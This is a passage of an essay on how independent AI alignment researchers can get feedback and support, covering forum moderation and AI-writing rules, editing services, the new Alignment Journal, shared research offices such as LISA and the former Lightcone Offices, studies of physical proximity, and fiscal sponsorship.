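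A funder with too few advisers could also assign them by lottery among the grantees who want one, then have independent readers compare the two groups' work without knowing who had been advised. BlueDot's 84 career transition grants would be enough to start with. Two groups of 42 would give a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, but that is larger than the average benefit Harkin and colleagues found for monitoring progress, so the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit. Several funders could detect smaller benefits by pooling their grantees.

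## Forum comments, editing services and public review

A researcher without an adviser can still publish the work and ask strangers what is wrong with it. This is free on the alignment forums, and a useful comment may arrive within hours. But nobody there is obliged to reply, and readers can like a post without checking it.

### Who may post

Anyone can register on LessWrong and submit a post. Moderators review a newcomer's first post before it appears, and tell newcomers to think of it as something like a job application. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but a non-member's post appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or moderator promotes it.

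Members can post directly on the Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member, and candidates must first earn "significant trust" from existing members. Some years ago, a researcher who had presented safety work at an AI conference and co-written a post that the moderators called great asked them publicly whether this record was enough for membership. The moderators said they would want more highly relevant papers or really great references. They added that they might be undervaluing research on making models transparent, because they had not followed it closely. The researcher had found it easier to get a paper into a conference and discuss it there than to get a post onto the forum.

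The moderator who replied compared membership to a seat on a journal's editorial board, which is much harder to get than the right to submit an article. The comparison is fair for someone who mainly wants feedback, since members also read LessWrong and can answer there. The moderator advised non-members to publish on LessWrong, wait a day and then message the team, who would say within 24 hours whether they would promote the post. Only one or two people a month did so, and the moderator could have handled ten times as many.

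The Alignment Forum's moderators would not usually give reasons for their decisions, because explaining every one would have taken two or three full-time staff. An author whose post stays off the forum therefore can't tell whether the moderators found a mistake, thought the topic unsuitable or weren't impressed.

### Text written with a chatbot

The earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* let authors put AI-written text in a section that readers had to click to open. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the site introduced blocks in 2026 that must contain any AI-written text, with a header showing which model produced it. Software checks the rest of the post for signs of AI writing. A newcomer's first post will probably fail the moderators' test if it was written jointly with a chatbot, though one moderator said this was not certain.

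Many newcomers evidently have their posts rejected. In *A Letter to the Editor*, a new member describes reading moderators' comments on rejected posts to learn the site's rules, and being surprised at how often the reason was known or suspected AI writing.

Some established authors dislike the rule too. In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor!*, one said that the rule would have required an AI label on several of their popular posts, which they had edited to varying degrees. Readers would take the label as permission to ignore the text, however much work the author had put in. This is a reasonable complaint from someone with a record of good posts, but newcomers have no such record for moderators to consider. Moderators also can't rely on votes to filter posts, since one regular user had seen clearly AI-written junk reach about 20 points.

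The EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement, is more permissive. It requires authors to disclose AI writing and makes low-quality posts less visible, but lets readers decide what to read. Its team has still seen many posts that look worthwhile but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

These rules matter more to people who work alone, because they have no colleague to edit a draft and so have more reason to ask a chatbot. They may also have no co-author who might notice a stray chatbot sentence. A careless author can also be banned from posting to arXiv, the repository where most machine learning researchers post papers before review. In May 2026, an arXiv moderator described a one-year ban for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI text in a paper, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes (Maruccia, 2026). After the ban, an author must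 get work through a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting to arXiv again.

### What a score tells the author

Readers on LessWrong vote posts and comments up or down. The resulting score, called karma, helps determine how prominently the site displays them, and votes from users with more karma count for more. A high score means that readers wanted others to see the text. On comments, readers can separately vote on whether they agree. Readers can cast either vote without checking the argument, so a researcher still needs someone to identify particular mistakes.

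In the comments on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, one user described an accidental comparison between two comments they had posted in the same discussion. The one written with help from the chatbot Claude received 13 upvotes, while the unaided one received 1, the user's own. The user said that Claude translated their thoughts into normal speech. The votes fit that explanation, but the comments may also have differed in content, timing or position on the page. A researcher could learn from such scores which comment readers preferred, but not whether the claims in either were true.

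Even well-known authors can get many votes and no criticism. In the LessWrong post *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) explained why they were starting a peer-reviewed journal. Soon after it appeared, the post had 89 points and no comments. Readers welcomed it, and they may have raised objections under the four earlier posts in the series. But the nine authors could not tell from the score whether anyone had looked for a flaw in their plan.

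The absence of criticism is weak evidence that a post is sound. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 300 people read a post containing a serious error. If 2% of them know enough to spot it, a tenth of those check the method, and half of those who check report what they find, the author can expect 0.3 comments about the error, and the chance that nobody mentions it is about 74%. If nobody reports an error, an author who began by thinking the work equally likely to be sound or seriously wrong should be about 57% confident that it is sound. If a single reader had promised to check the method, and had a 60% chance of finding and reporting such an error, a clean report from that reader would justify about 71% confidence.

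Commenters can also address the wrong question. In a long LessWrong discussion about formal review, one participant said that forum discussions contain a lot of judgment about whether research is worth doing, but not much about whether its details are right. An established alignment researcher similarly said that typical commenters don't seem to know enough machine learning to assess the details of a technical paper. Both were giving impressions and had not counted comments, but they knew the forums well, and the researcher had written several detailed technical comments there in the previous six months.

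The researcher with the hypothetical classifier for false statements could expect the same treatment. Commenters might argue about whether lie detection would still work on a much more capable model. That is a good question, but it would not help anyone notice that most of the false sentences contain "not", because readers would have to see the sentences to notice that. The author could make this much more likely by printing twenty of them in the post, chosen at random, and asking how a classifier might label them correctly without detecting whether they are true, which readers can answer without knowing any machine learning.

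### A free editor

LessWrong has also paid a professional editor, Justis, to comment on drafts. As Justis described the service in 2025, any user with at least 100 karma could start a chat from a button below the draft. The service was free, and Justis aimed to reply within about a day. Authors could ask for spelling and grammar corrections, feedback on clarity or fit with the site, or a "sanity check" of the argument. They could ignore any of the advice, but had to intend to publish the result on LessWrong in some form.

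The service seems to have had room for more work. Users could submit a whole series of posts, and in four years the site had asked only one person to slow down. One user said the editor had pointed out several recurring faults in their writing, so the advice would improve later posts too. Another got exactly the feedback they wanted and realised how much they would like to change, but then became busy with other things and left the draft unpublished. An editor can help someone finish a post but won't check a month later whether they published it.

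The karma requirement excludes many of the people who would benefit most. Newcomers have no karma when they submit their first post, which moderators use to decide whether to let them in. If that post gets through, they would need roughly eight comments as popular as the one written with Claude to reach the threshold.

Justis can follow most technical submissions and would be well placed to notice terms that only the author uses, or a conclusion stronger than the reported results. Checking the data is a separate job, so in the classifier project an editor might well ask what "unfamiliar subjects" means but would have no particular reason to open the file of test sentences.

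Justis also recommends trying a chatbot, but warns that chatbots miss subtler inconsistencies and often change the meaning when they reword a sentence. Specialised AI services may do better. The Alignment Journal, which MacKinlay and colleagues are starting, has considered giving its reviewers reports from one called Refine, which costs $30 to $50 a paper and takes about half an hour. Its editors say people generally consider these reports much better than those of ordinary chatbots, but they cite no test. A grantee can afford the fee, and could test the service by first sending it a draft with a known error.

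### When experts comment in private

A good post may get no useful reply because the people able to criticise it do so elsewhere. The established researcher who was sceptical of forum comments regularly gave authors private feedback on their papers. Making it public would have taken perhaps ten times as much work, because the researcher would have had to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would have held the text to a higher standard. Even this researcher's public comments mostly addressed particular people whose views the researcher already knew.

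Independent researchers with few contacts are at a disadvantage that better posts will only partly remove. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for his own team, told Transformer that it is much easier to deal with someone he already knows than with a stranger he has to vet first. Experts with limited time will usually feel the same about reading drafts.

A critic on a call can also correct mistakes that a commenter can't, because the critic can hear each answer and challenge it again, as Pope did with Turner. A commenter who gets an evasive answer usually moves on to read something else. An author who has waited a week without a useful reply would do better to send one narrow question to each of three people than to conclude that the idea is worthless or beyond criticism. The post still helps, because each recipient can read it before deciding whether to talk.

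### Volunteers who reviewed forum posts

In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret reviewed forum posts in public to learn what peer review for alignment would look like. They completed at least two reviews, and for the first two they asked people which work they wanted reviewed.

The main objection was that public reviews could hurt authors' feelings. One commenter pointed out that academic reviews are usually private, whereas an author's friends would read a public one. Accomplished authors already avoided posting for fear of damaging their reputations, and a prominent negative review of unpolished thoughts could discourage more of them. The commenter therefore wanted reviewers to get permission first. One reviewer answered that anyone who publishes where other researchers can respond should value a careful review, but agreed that reviewers should at least tell authors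 beforehand.

Asking authors for permission is kinder, but it lets those who most need correction refuse. For an independent researcher, the risk of a critical review is worth taking, because criticism from three careful readers is much better than learning from a funder that the work persuaded no one. The trial doesn't show how many errors such reviews catch, because Shimi and colleagues were exploring what a review should contain and would have needed many more posts to measure its effect.

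LessWrong also holds a yearly review in which users reassess older posts. One supporter of the review thought that detailed checks were probably more useful soon after publication, and that a later review was better for judging whether the work had mattered. A researcher on a one-year grant would get that later judgment after the grant had ended.

### The dispute over formal review

Supporters of formal review argue that it catches some errors, makes authors write more clearly and helps readers find the best work. One of them doubted that researchers already get enough criticism by sending drafts to their peers. Hearing from people with different assumptions is uncomfortable, and acting on their criticism takes effort, so most people will ask for less of this criticism than they need.

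The established researcher did not expect reviewers to help much, because they would have to reason better than the authors and would probably repeat familiar disagreements about whether a project was worthwhile. The researcher had already spent about six months in total on such debates. Another participant replied that reviewers could make just as many mistakes as the author, as long as they made different ones. The researcher conceded the point but still did not expect reviewers to find the problems.

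Both can be right, depending on who the reviewers are. A panel of forum regulars would have the same blind spots as a peer group, while reviewers from another field could notice some of what they miss. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers are familiar tools in that field, so a reviewer from it might immediately ask about the word "not" in the classifier project.

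Existing conferences have such reviewers, but their reviews are slow. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Advocates of an alignment journal said around four months was a good turnaround. A grantee who finished a draft in month nine of a one-year grant would get the reviews as the funding ended.

The reviews may also be poor. Conferences require people to review difficult papers without pay, and according to Transformer, overworked academics increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Few reviewers know alignment well, and organisers don't always assign those who do to the right paper. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), whose authors present at an annual conference, abandoned its single yearly deadline in October, partly because assigning all reviewers at once meant choosing them by availability and not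 necessarily by expertise. Editors will now choose reviewers for each paper as it arrives.

Unaffiliated authors also face small administrative delays. Algorithmic Learning Theory, a conference for mathematical work on learning, takes papers through the website OpenReview. New users with an institutional email address get an account automatically, while others may wait up to two weeks for approval, according to the conference's *Submission instructions*. For the deadline of 12 October 2026, an independent researcher new to the site had to register by 28 September to allow for the full two weeks.

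Many alignment researchers avoid these venues. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected their reasons in a 2023 post that Transformer summarises. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. The first reason makes sense for an employee at a research organisation but not for someone who works alone. The second applies even more to independents, who may learn enough from writing one conference paper with an experienced co-author to justify the delay, whatever the reviewers say.

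### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, the newest attempt to provide expert review, opened to all authors on 22 October 2026. It accepts papers at any time and in any format, and pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early. It will publish a reviewer's summary with each accepted paper. Under the journal's early plans, the summary should cover the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and say who would benefit from reading it. Reviewers may sign the summary. For an unaffiliated author, a signed summary could partly serve as a reference, since a funder could read what an expert thought after studying the work closely.

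The organisers first tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. They offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for the summary, which came to about $850 a paper. Authors and reviewers argued over the summaries much less than the organisers had feared. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond afterwards. The organisers suspected that reviewers had sent the first reports quickly because of the conference deadline, and they had not yet paid anyone, so the trial can't show how much the money helped.

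The journal's planned budget was about $3,000 a paper. One proposed schedule would pay reviewers $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the summary. A reviewer who wrote an excellent report on a 20-page paper in two weeks, and then the summary, would earn $1,500. Anyone can volunteer to review a particular paper, and editors judge volunteers by their expertise. An independent researcher with the right background could therefore earn money and practice finding errors in other people's work.

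The journal will suit only some independent researchers. In September the Alignment Journal said that the significance of a paper's main claim should not depend on any particular model, dataset or benchmark. It will reject without review any study that reports what someone found inside a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. The classifier project uses one model and one set of sentences, so the journal would probably reject it without commenting on the method. The journal welcomes proofs, counterexamples, failed attempts at formalisation and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". A theorist whose work is too unusual for a machine learning conference can now submit it to the journal, provided that the argument is clear enough for a stranger to test. Benson-Tilsen's illegible problems might qualify once someone has made progress on stating them.

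Authors must also post a preprint under their own names on arXiv or one of four other repositories. A researcher whom arXiv had banned over AI text would need one of the other four to accept the paper before the journal could consider it.

It is too early to say how fast the journal will be. On the day it opened to everyone, its website showed four papers under review, three based on mathematical results and one a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. Together they needed nine reviewers but had only three, and two papers had none. Some of the papers may have been new, since the journal had begun inviting selected papers only in September, but the shortage fits its founders' view that reviewers' attention is the scarce resource.

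The Alignment Journal is funded for its first year. Its founders say it could fail by wasting researchers' time or by becoming an obstacle that people pass only for status, and they have promised to publish its turnaround times, reviewer load and author satisfaction. A researcher planning a twelve-month grant should wait for the first turnaround figures before counting on a decision in time for the next application.

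## Shared offices and coworking hubs

Several organisations run offices for people who work on AI safety, and some admit independent researchers. People who share an office can spot problems in each other's research before it is written up, whereas reviewers and forum readers see it only afterwards. Officemates may also comment on early ideas, notice when someone stops turning up, and introduce each other to collaborators and employers, though they have no duty to do so.

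### What a neighbour might notice

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) runs one of these offices. LISA says that in an ordinary office it is hard to find, for example, someone who can help set up machine learning software or spend ten minutes criticizing a new idea. Such requests are too small to justify a call with an adviser, so a person working at home may never make them.

People in a shared office can also catch mistakes that the researcher doesn't know to ask about. In the classifier project, a neighbour might see the test sentences on the screen, or hear the researcher complain at lunch that they are repetitive, and ask why so many of the false ones contain "not". This depends on luck and on whether the researcher talks about the boring parts of the work.

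A shared office also lets people see when their neighbours work, but this provides only weak accountability because they can't see what anyone achieved. An office is therefore more likely to get a researcher to start work at nine than to drop a failing project. Colleagues can also get someone to take a break, as they did for the researcher who moved to an office midway through a two-month trial.

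One person who spent a summer at the Lightcone Offices, a Berkeley hub that has since closed, estimated that they had learned more than three times as fast there as before because they talked to so many alignment researchers. They gave this estimate in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. They were taking part in MATS at the time, so some of the gain may have come from the programme. They were comparing the office with a place where nobody else worked on alignment, which is the situation of many independent researchers.

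### Who can get a desk

FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley, opened in March 2023. About six months later, when it first invited applications from anyone, it had about 30 members, mostly from four organisations. It hoped to grow to 40 to 50 members by adding one to three more organisations and "perhaps a handful" of independent members.

LISA opened in September 2023 and has housed training programmes and research organisations alongside individual researchers. Its members have included ARENA, the course that ended the MIRI contractor's unproductive autumn, and Apollo Research, which employed the person who helped the contractor build a first experiment. Sharing an office makes independent researchers more likely to meet people who can help them in these ways.

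Constellation, also in Berkeley, runs several fellowships and an incubator for new organisations. Its visiting fellowship, which Constellation describes as "lightly-structured", pays full-time AI safety researchers to work from its building for a few months. Trajectory Labs has run an office in Toronto since January 2025 and seems the most open to people without an employer. It had over 30 members when it announced itself, including students, volunteers and people changing careers. Most members who worked on AI safety full time were independent or worked remotely for nonprofits.

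| Hub | Who may enter | Price | Length of stay | Independent members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR Labs, Berkeley | Individuals and organisations working on AI safety, by application | Free for visitors. Longer-term members pay enough to cover running costs | Up to four weeks for visitors, or longer as a member | A minority in 2023 |
| LISA, London | Mainly researchers with a record of good work or a convincing reference | Free for some short visits. Residents pay according to their circumstances | Short visits or long-term residence | Several, alongside remote employees and academics |
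| Constellation, Berkeley | Visiting fellows, and "select" individuals and teams | Fellows receive funding | Three to six months for fellows. Others make short visits or have ongoing access | Not stated |
| Trajectory Labs, Toronto | People in AI safety or related work, by application | Free in 2025 | Not stated | Many of the full-time researchers |

The terms for FAR Labs come from FAR.AI's current page, *Supporting innovation in trustworthy & secure AI*, which also lists daily lunch and dinner. LISA has said it does not want money to keep anyone out and that people who can't pay should still get in touch. Other hubs include Mox in San Francisco and CEEALAR, a residential hub in Blackpool, north-west England.

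At a hub full of employees, an independent researcher can meet people who know which teams are hiring and whose managers may take an interest in a promising stranger. But employees already have colleagues to eat lunch with, and they may be unable to discuss unpublished work. People at a hub full of independents have more reason to look for company but may know less about how to run a project.

### Why the Lightcone Offices closed

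Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened its Berkeley offices in August 2021 and closed them in March 2023. Lightcone estimates that 500 to 600 people used them in all, and over 100 had more or less permanent access. Its main reason for closing them had little to do with whether they helped the people who worked there.

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, said the office was valuable only if the surrounding community of alignment researchers and effective altruists was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this for some time, and his doubts grew after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the community. He also thought people worried about AI had helped found the leading AI companies and had probably sped up AI development. He no longer wanted to spend Lightcone's money and energy on helping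 this community grow more or less indiscriminately.

His colleague Ben Pace gave reasons that matter more for independent researchers. Pace thought few new projects had come out of collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history together. He also thought members had invested little in each other, with exceptions including a series of mathematics talks, sessions run by Wentworth, and the teams working on shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of how values form. Pace also found an office hard to improve. Having promised people desks, the organisers mostly had to leave them alone, and he felt he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week there to know how it was working.

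Pace and the summer visitor who learned three times as fast could both be right, because a newcomer can learn a lot from lunchtime conversations that never lead to a joint project. The office may have been good for upskilling and still have disappointed organisers who hoped for new research.

Lightcone's office was also expensive. Rent came to about $70,000 a month, food and drink to $35,000 and contractors to $5,000, and Lightcone's own staff time cost about $75,000 a year. The total was roughly $1.4 million a year, or about $14,000 for each of 100 regular members, which is more than a fifth of an average career transition grant from BlueDot. Lightcone could have run the office for less, since it paid about one and a half times the necessary rent so that it could leave at short notice.

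Members had about eight weeks' notice of the closure. Organisations coped well. FAR.AI, one of three organisations whose main office was there, opened FAR Labs the same month, and one commenter understood that the tenants had raised money for a new office within a few weeks. Individuals who wanted to stay could ask to rent a room from the landlord, WeWork, for $1,000 to $6,000 a month. A researcher who gets company, meals and feedback from one office can lose all three at once for reasons unrelated to their work.

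Lightcone still brings people together in person at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue it now runs. Lighthaven mostly hosts events and programmes and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff. Pace wrote when explaining the closure that he would prefer something like an ongoing festival of workshops and retreats, "with perhaps a small office for independent alignment researchers".

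### What the hubs report about their results

LISA says that organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute have hired its residents, but it doesn't say how many were hired or out of how many. LISA also mostly admits people with a record of good research or a strong reference. Such people would often have found jobs anyway, so some of the hiring reflects who got in and not the help they received (a selection effect). To estimate the benefit of the office, LISA would need to follow similar applicants who did not get a desk.

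Constellation's website quotes praise from well-known users. One professor writes that it is the only place where he has felt part of a team of very clever people giving their all to something meaningful, and the head of a research organisation says that every lunch starts rich discussions. The quotations are good evidence that some established people enjoy working there, but Constellation chose them, and an unknown newcomer might not have the same kind of discussions.

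Lightcone measured attendance by counting how many people used their keycards each week, and estimated that guests would add 30% to 50%. Pace learned more from interviews he held shortly before announcing the closure. He spoke with the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other people for about 45 minutes each, or about 12 hours in total. Although he had helped to run the office for a year and a half, he learned of several good effects that he had not known about. Any hub could hold such interviews every year, preferably with an interviewer who has no say in who keeps a desk.

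### Laboratories moved by asbestos

People who want to work together often choose to sit together, so comparing neighbours with non-neighbours exaggerates the effect of sharing an office. Researchers therefore look for cases where someone else decided where people sat. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) uses the removal of asbestos from the Jussieu university campus in Paris. Laboratories there had to move in five waves between 1997 and 2014, often at short notice and with little influence over where they went.

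Catalini matched the laboratories' locations to 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs. He compared the change in each pair's collaboration after the move with the change over the same years in pairs that had not moved together or apart. Moving into the same building made a pair about 3.5 times as likely to publish together. The effect came mostly from laboratories that worked on different topics and would otherwise have had trouble finding each other.

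The ratio is large, but the starting point was low, since only 0.4% of all pairs published together in any given year. As a rough illustration, a laboratory with ten potential partners, each with that chance, would have about a 4% chance of publishing with at least one of them in a year. Multiplying each partner's chance by 3.5 raises the total to about 13%. A researcher who takes a desk for a year in the hope of finding a co-author will probably not find one.

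Separation had no significant effect on whether a pair collaborated. Clancy, who reviews innovation research in a newsletter, concludes more generally that being close matters for starting a relationship and much less for continuing it. This would be good news for anyone who can afford only a short stay at a hub. However, the separated laboratories were still on the same campus, with no pair more than about 450 metres apart, so people could walk over to see each other. A researcher who flies home from Berkeley can't do that.

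Even brief contact may help people find collaborators. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly put scientists in the same room for a 90-minute session to share information. This raised by 75% the probability that two of them would apply for a grant together. But the scientists already worked for the same university and could easily meet afterwards.

A laboratory has its own staff, equipment and income, and can take on a side project without giving up its main one. A solo researcher with a single twelve-month grant has less room for side projects, but more need of a collaborator. Catalini's results support the claim that shared offices introduce people who would not otherwise meet, but the study did not test whether neighbours find errors in work that a researcher does alone.

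### Start-ups on the same floor

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) comes closer, because it followed start-ups that ran separate projects in a large American coworking space. The study covered 251 start-ups over 30 months. Managers gave each free room to the next start-up on a waiting list, so the start-ups did not choose their neighbours. The researchers recorded whether each start-up adopted web tools that another on the same floor already used, such as software that tracks website errors.

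NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment* reports that a start-up was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool used by another start-up if their rooms were within 20 metres' walk of each other. Beyond that distance, pairs on the same floor generally influenced each other no more than pairs on different floors. The exception was start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart, which also influenced each other if they had access to a common area such as a kitchen. An independent researcher offered a quiet desk at the far end of a hub should probably ask for one near the kitchen instead.

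Roche and colleagues found that neighbours mattered most when there were many tools to choose from or when the start-up had never used that type of tool before. They found no effect when there were few options. This makes sense if people learn things from neighbours that are hard to find out from a website, such as which product is a nuisance to maintain. A researcher choosing software for the classifier project could benefit in the same way.

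The hub held a lunch every Friday for about 250 people and recorded the order in which they arrived. Start-ups with nearby rooms were more likely to arrive close together. Being neighbours had the largest effect on tool adoption when the start-ups went to the same lunches and differed in industry, gender composition and existing tools. But people tended to socialise with those who resembled them, so they missed some of the most useful conversations. Start-ups surrounded by a moderate mix of similar and different neighbours were the most likely to raise money, though only if they went to the lunches.

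The study excluded the ground floor, where individuals used hot desks, because the managers assigned those desks to people and not to whole start-ups. The data therefore leave out the people who most resemble independent researchers. Adopting a neighbour's tool is also different from having the neighbour correct a mistake, and if the tool is bad, adopting it spreads the error. The study is good evidence that information travels between people with separate projects, but only over short distances and mainly when they talk.

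### Teams in one city and teams in several

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) is the largest study of distance, though it covers people who already work together. It compared teams based in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. It counted a paper as disruptive if later papers that cited it tended not to cite the work in its reference list, which suggests that it had replaced that work. By this measure, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA is among the most disruptive ever published, while the 2001 paper on the human genome mostly developed existing ideas.

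As the distance between team members grew from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28% to 22%. Most of this gap disappeared when Lin and colleagues adjusted for field, period, team size, individual authors and several other differences, which left shares of 20.4% and 19.5%. The sample is large enough to make the remaining gap statistically clear, but the gap is too small to base a choice of where to live on. Remote teams' papers also received more citations on average.

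Lin and colleagues also examined who did what in each team, using author contribution statements from 89,575 papers in four journals. When the same scientists switched from local to remote teams, the share who helped to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the share who performed experiments hardly changed. In remote teams, the chance that two authors conceived the research together fell from 33% for pairs with equal citations to 23% for pairs with the widest gap, whereas in local teams the citation gap had almost no effect.

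These figures don't apply directly to someone who works alone, because every paper in the comparison had several authors, whether in one place or in several. They are more relevant to people with remote advisers. A junior researcher and a well-known adviser who meet only on video calls may find it easier to discuss a result than to choose a problem together. A researcher who can afford only one trip should therefore use it to plan the project with the adviser rather than to go through the results. However, coauthors chose for themselves whether to work remotely, so distance may not be what changed their roles.

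### Getting in without a reputation

Hubs have to select their members, because one person can disturb a whole room, and they mostly do so by reputation. LISA looks for a record of good research or a convincing reference, along with humility, curiosity and cultural fit. Where possible, it asks mentors, doctoral supervisors and employers for their opinion. It also says that people are less productive when they work alone, and concludes that support should mostly go to those who already have mentors or collaborators, or who have an exceptional record.

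This is a reasonable way to fill a limited number of desks with productive people, but it favours researchers who already have part of what a supervisor provides. Someone like Möhn, who had neither a mentor nor a reference, would have struggled to get in. LISA also planned annual fellowships that would have provided something close to supervision. Fellows would have met its research director regularly for criticism and reported progress every three months. But these fellowships, too, were only for people who had already shown evidence of strong research.

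Selecting people by reputation can fail to identify good researchers. Pace recalls that in the last year of the Lightcone Offices he mostly invited people in good standing in the community, for example because they had major funding or widely read research. He came to think that many of them had done no great work. Habryka felt strong social pressure to exclude interesting people who were slightly awkward, gave in to it, and later called this "probably a terrible mistake". Such pressure is especially likely to harm independent researchers with unusual ideas, because they lack the credibility that an employer's name would give them.

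Alternatively, a hub can let people in briefly and judge them by how they work. Pace came to prefer a workshop of about four days, followed by longer support for a few participants. Free visits and public events similarly let newcomers become known. Trajectory Labs holds several events a week and presents them as a route into the field, so a newcomer can meet members before applying for a desk.

### Rent, visas and short visits

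Researchers who get a free desk in Berkeley still have to pay for housing, and those from abroad need the right to stay in the country. LISA was founded in London partly because many capable people can't or don't want to move to the San Francisco Bay Area for visa, partner or family reasons, and partly because Britain's immigration rules were more favourable to researchers. It helps members with immigration and accommodation, and has planned legal and payroll services. A London office gives researchers another place to move to, but it doesn't help those who don't want to move at all, such as Byrnes and Möhn.

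Visiting a hub is cheaper than moving to one. Someone with a twelve-month grant could spend four free weeks at FAR Labs and pay only for travel and lodging. The best time is probably around the third month, when there are first results to discuss and still time to fix a serious error or change the plan. The visitor should try to arrange regular calls with two or three people before leaving, since chance conversations stop when the visit ends.

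A local hub would also suit people who can't give up a whole week. LISA expected some members living in London to come in only once or twice a week. A parent with fifteen hours for research could get most of the lunches that way and still write at home.

### Neighbours who come to agree

Catalini found that laboratories at Jussieu became more similar in the topics they studied and the papers they cited after moving in together, even when he excluded papers they had written together. Pairs that moved apart became less similar. His paper opens with the example of Robert Solow, an economist who had planned a career in statistics and econometrics. Solow's office was near Paul Samuelson's, and as the two future Nobel laureates talked regularly, Solow's interests shifted towards mainstream economics.

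Solow's story shows that convergence can be good. A newcomer who keeps switching topics may do better after settling on a neighbour's problem, because someone nearby then knows enough to find mistakes. But some people go independent to pursue an agenda that nobody else is working on. If such a researcher drifts to the office's favourite topic, the field loses the only person working on the original one. Neighbours who share assumptions also miss the same errors, as peer groups do.

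Habryka reported that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley, and that many said they thought better away from the centre of the community. He did not know whether they really became more productive. A commenter blamed an unclear but important status hierarchy, in which people felt they had to hold certain views to seem sensible. The pressure had grown as money became scarcer after the fall of FTX. An independent researcher whose next grant may depend on a neighbour's recommendation has good reason not to tell that neighbour that their project is mistaken.

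Charging for desks may reduce this pressure. Lightcone says social relations at Lighthaven are less "weird and sycophantic" because it mostly charges for things. Someone who pays for a desk owes the host less than someone who received it as a favour. But prices exclude people with small grants. A funder could solve both problems by including the cost of a desk in the grant and letting the researcher choose the hub.

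Hubs can also try to admit people with different views. One regular user of the Lightcone Offices advised the founders of a future hub to select people who wanted to understand agents (systems that pursue goals) over those who wanted to reduce AI risk. Another commenter strongly disagreed, because this would tie the hub to one way of doing research. LISA promises to support a range of agendas so that they don't all fail together. Variety helps only if members talk to people outside their own group, which the start-ups at the Friday lunches tended not to do. A host could help by seating a theorist beside an experimenter and asking each to explain a current problem to the other.

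## Administrative support for people without an employer

An employer deducts tax and social insurance from salaries, signs contracts, often arranges health insurance and can apply for visas. A research employer also provides computing, a library, an ethics board and an affiliation to list on papers. A grantee has to arrange these things or do without them. Administrative support does not replace a supervisor's feedback on ideas, but it is the only part of a supervised job that a researcher can simply buy. Several charities sell it to people working on AI safety.

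Researchers need different kinds of support. The hypothetical classifier project needs computing power but probably no ethics review, because it has no human participants. A researcher who pays people to guess whether a chatbot is lying may need an ethics review before starting. A theorist might need little beyond health insurance, since most machine learning papers are free to read.

### Where the money and the liability go

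With a direct grant, the funder pays the researcher, who signs the agreement and owes any tax. There is no fee, but also no employer to apply for a visa. Some donors can't pay this way because their money is in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that pays out gifts on the donor's advice. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* explains that a person without their own charity has to find a fiscal sponsor to receive such a gift. For grants made through its platform, Manifund handles the sponsorship, gets the agreement signed and transfers the money.

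A fiscal sponsor receives the grant in the researcher's place. Ashgro's *FAQs* describe the comprehensive form, in which the project legally becomes part of the sponsor and the researcher becomes the sponsor's employee. The sponsor does the accounts and handles tax compliance, though the researcher still pays normal income tax on the salary. Under the Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information*, the sponsor is the grantee and is responsible for the terms of the grant. The agreement between sponsor and project must also state that the sponsor keeps "complete discretion and control" over the money. In the other general type, the project is an independent organisation, often waiting for tax-exempt status. Someone working alone would normally use the comprehensive form.

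An employer of record is a company that legally employs someone in a country where the organisation paying for the work has no office. It issues a local contract and runs the payroll, while the paying organisation directs the work. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also sponsors other projects, hires through its American and British entities and uses an employer of record elsewhere, according to its *Special Projects*. This could suit someone like Möhn, who lived in Japan. An employer of record doesn't normally receive charitable grants, so a grantee would usually need a sponsor as well.

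A university affiliate post is typically an unpaid title, such as visiting researcher. Grants still go to the researcher unless the university agrees to administer them, in which case it may take a share. Affiliates often get library access and an email address, and some can use the university's ethics board. Applicants usually need a member of staff to vouch for them, which is hard to arrange without contacts.

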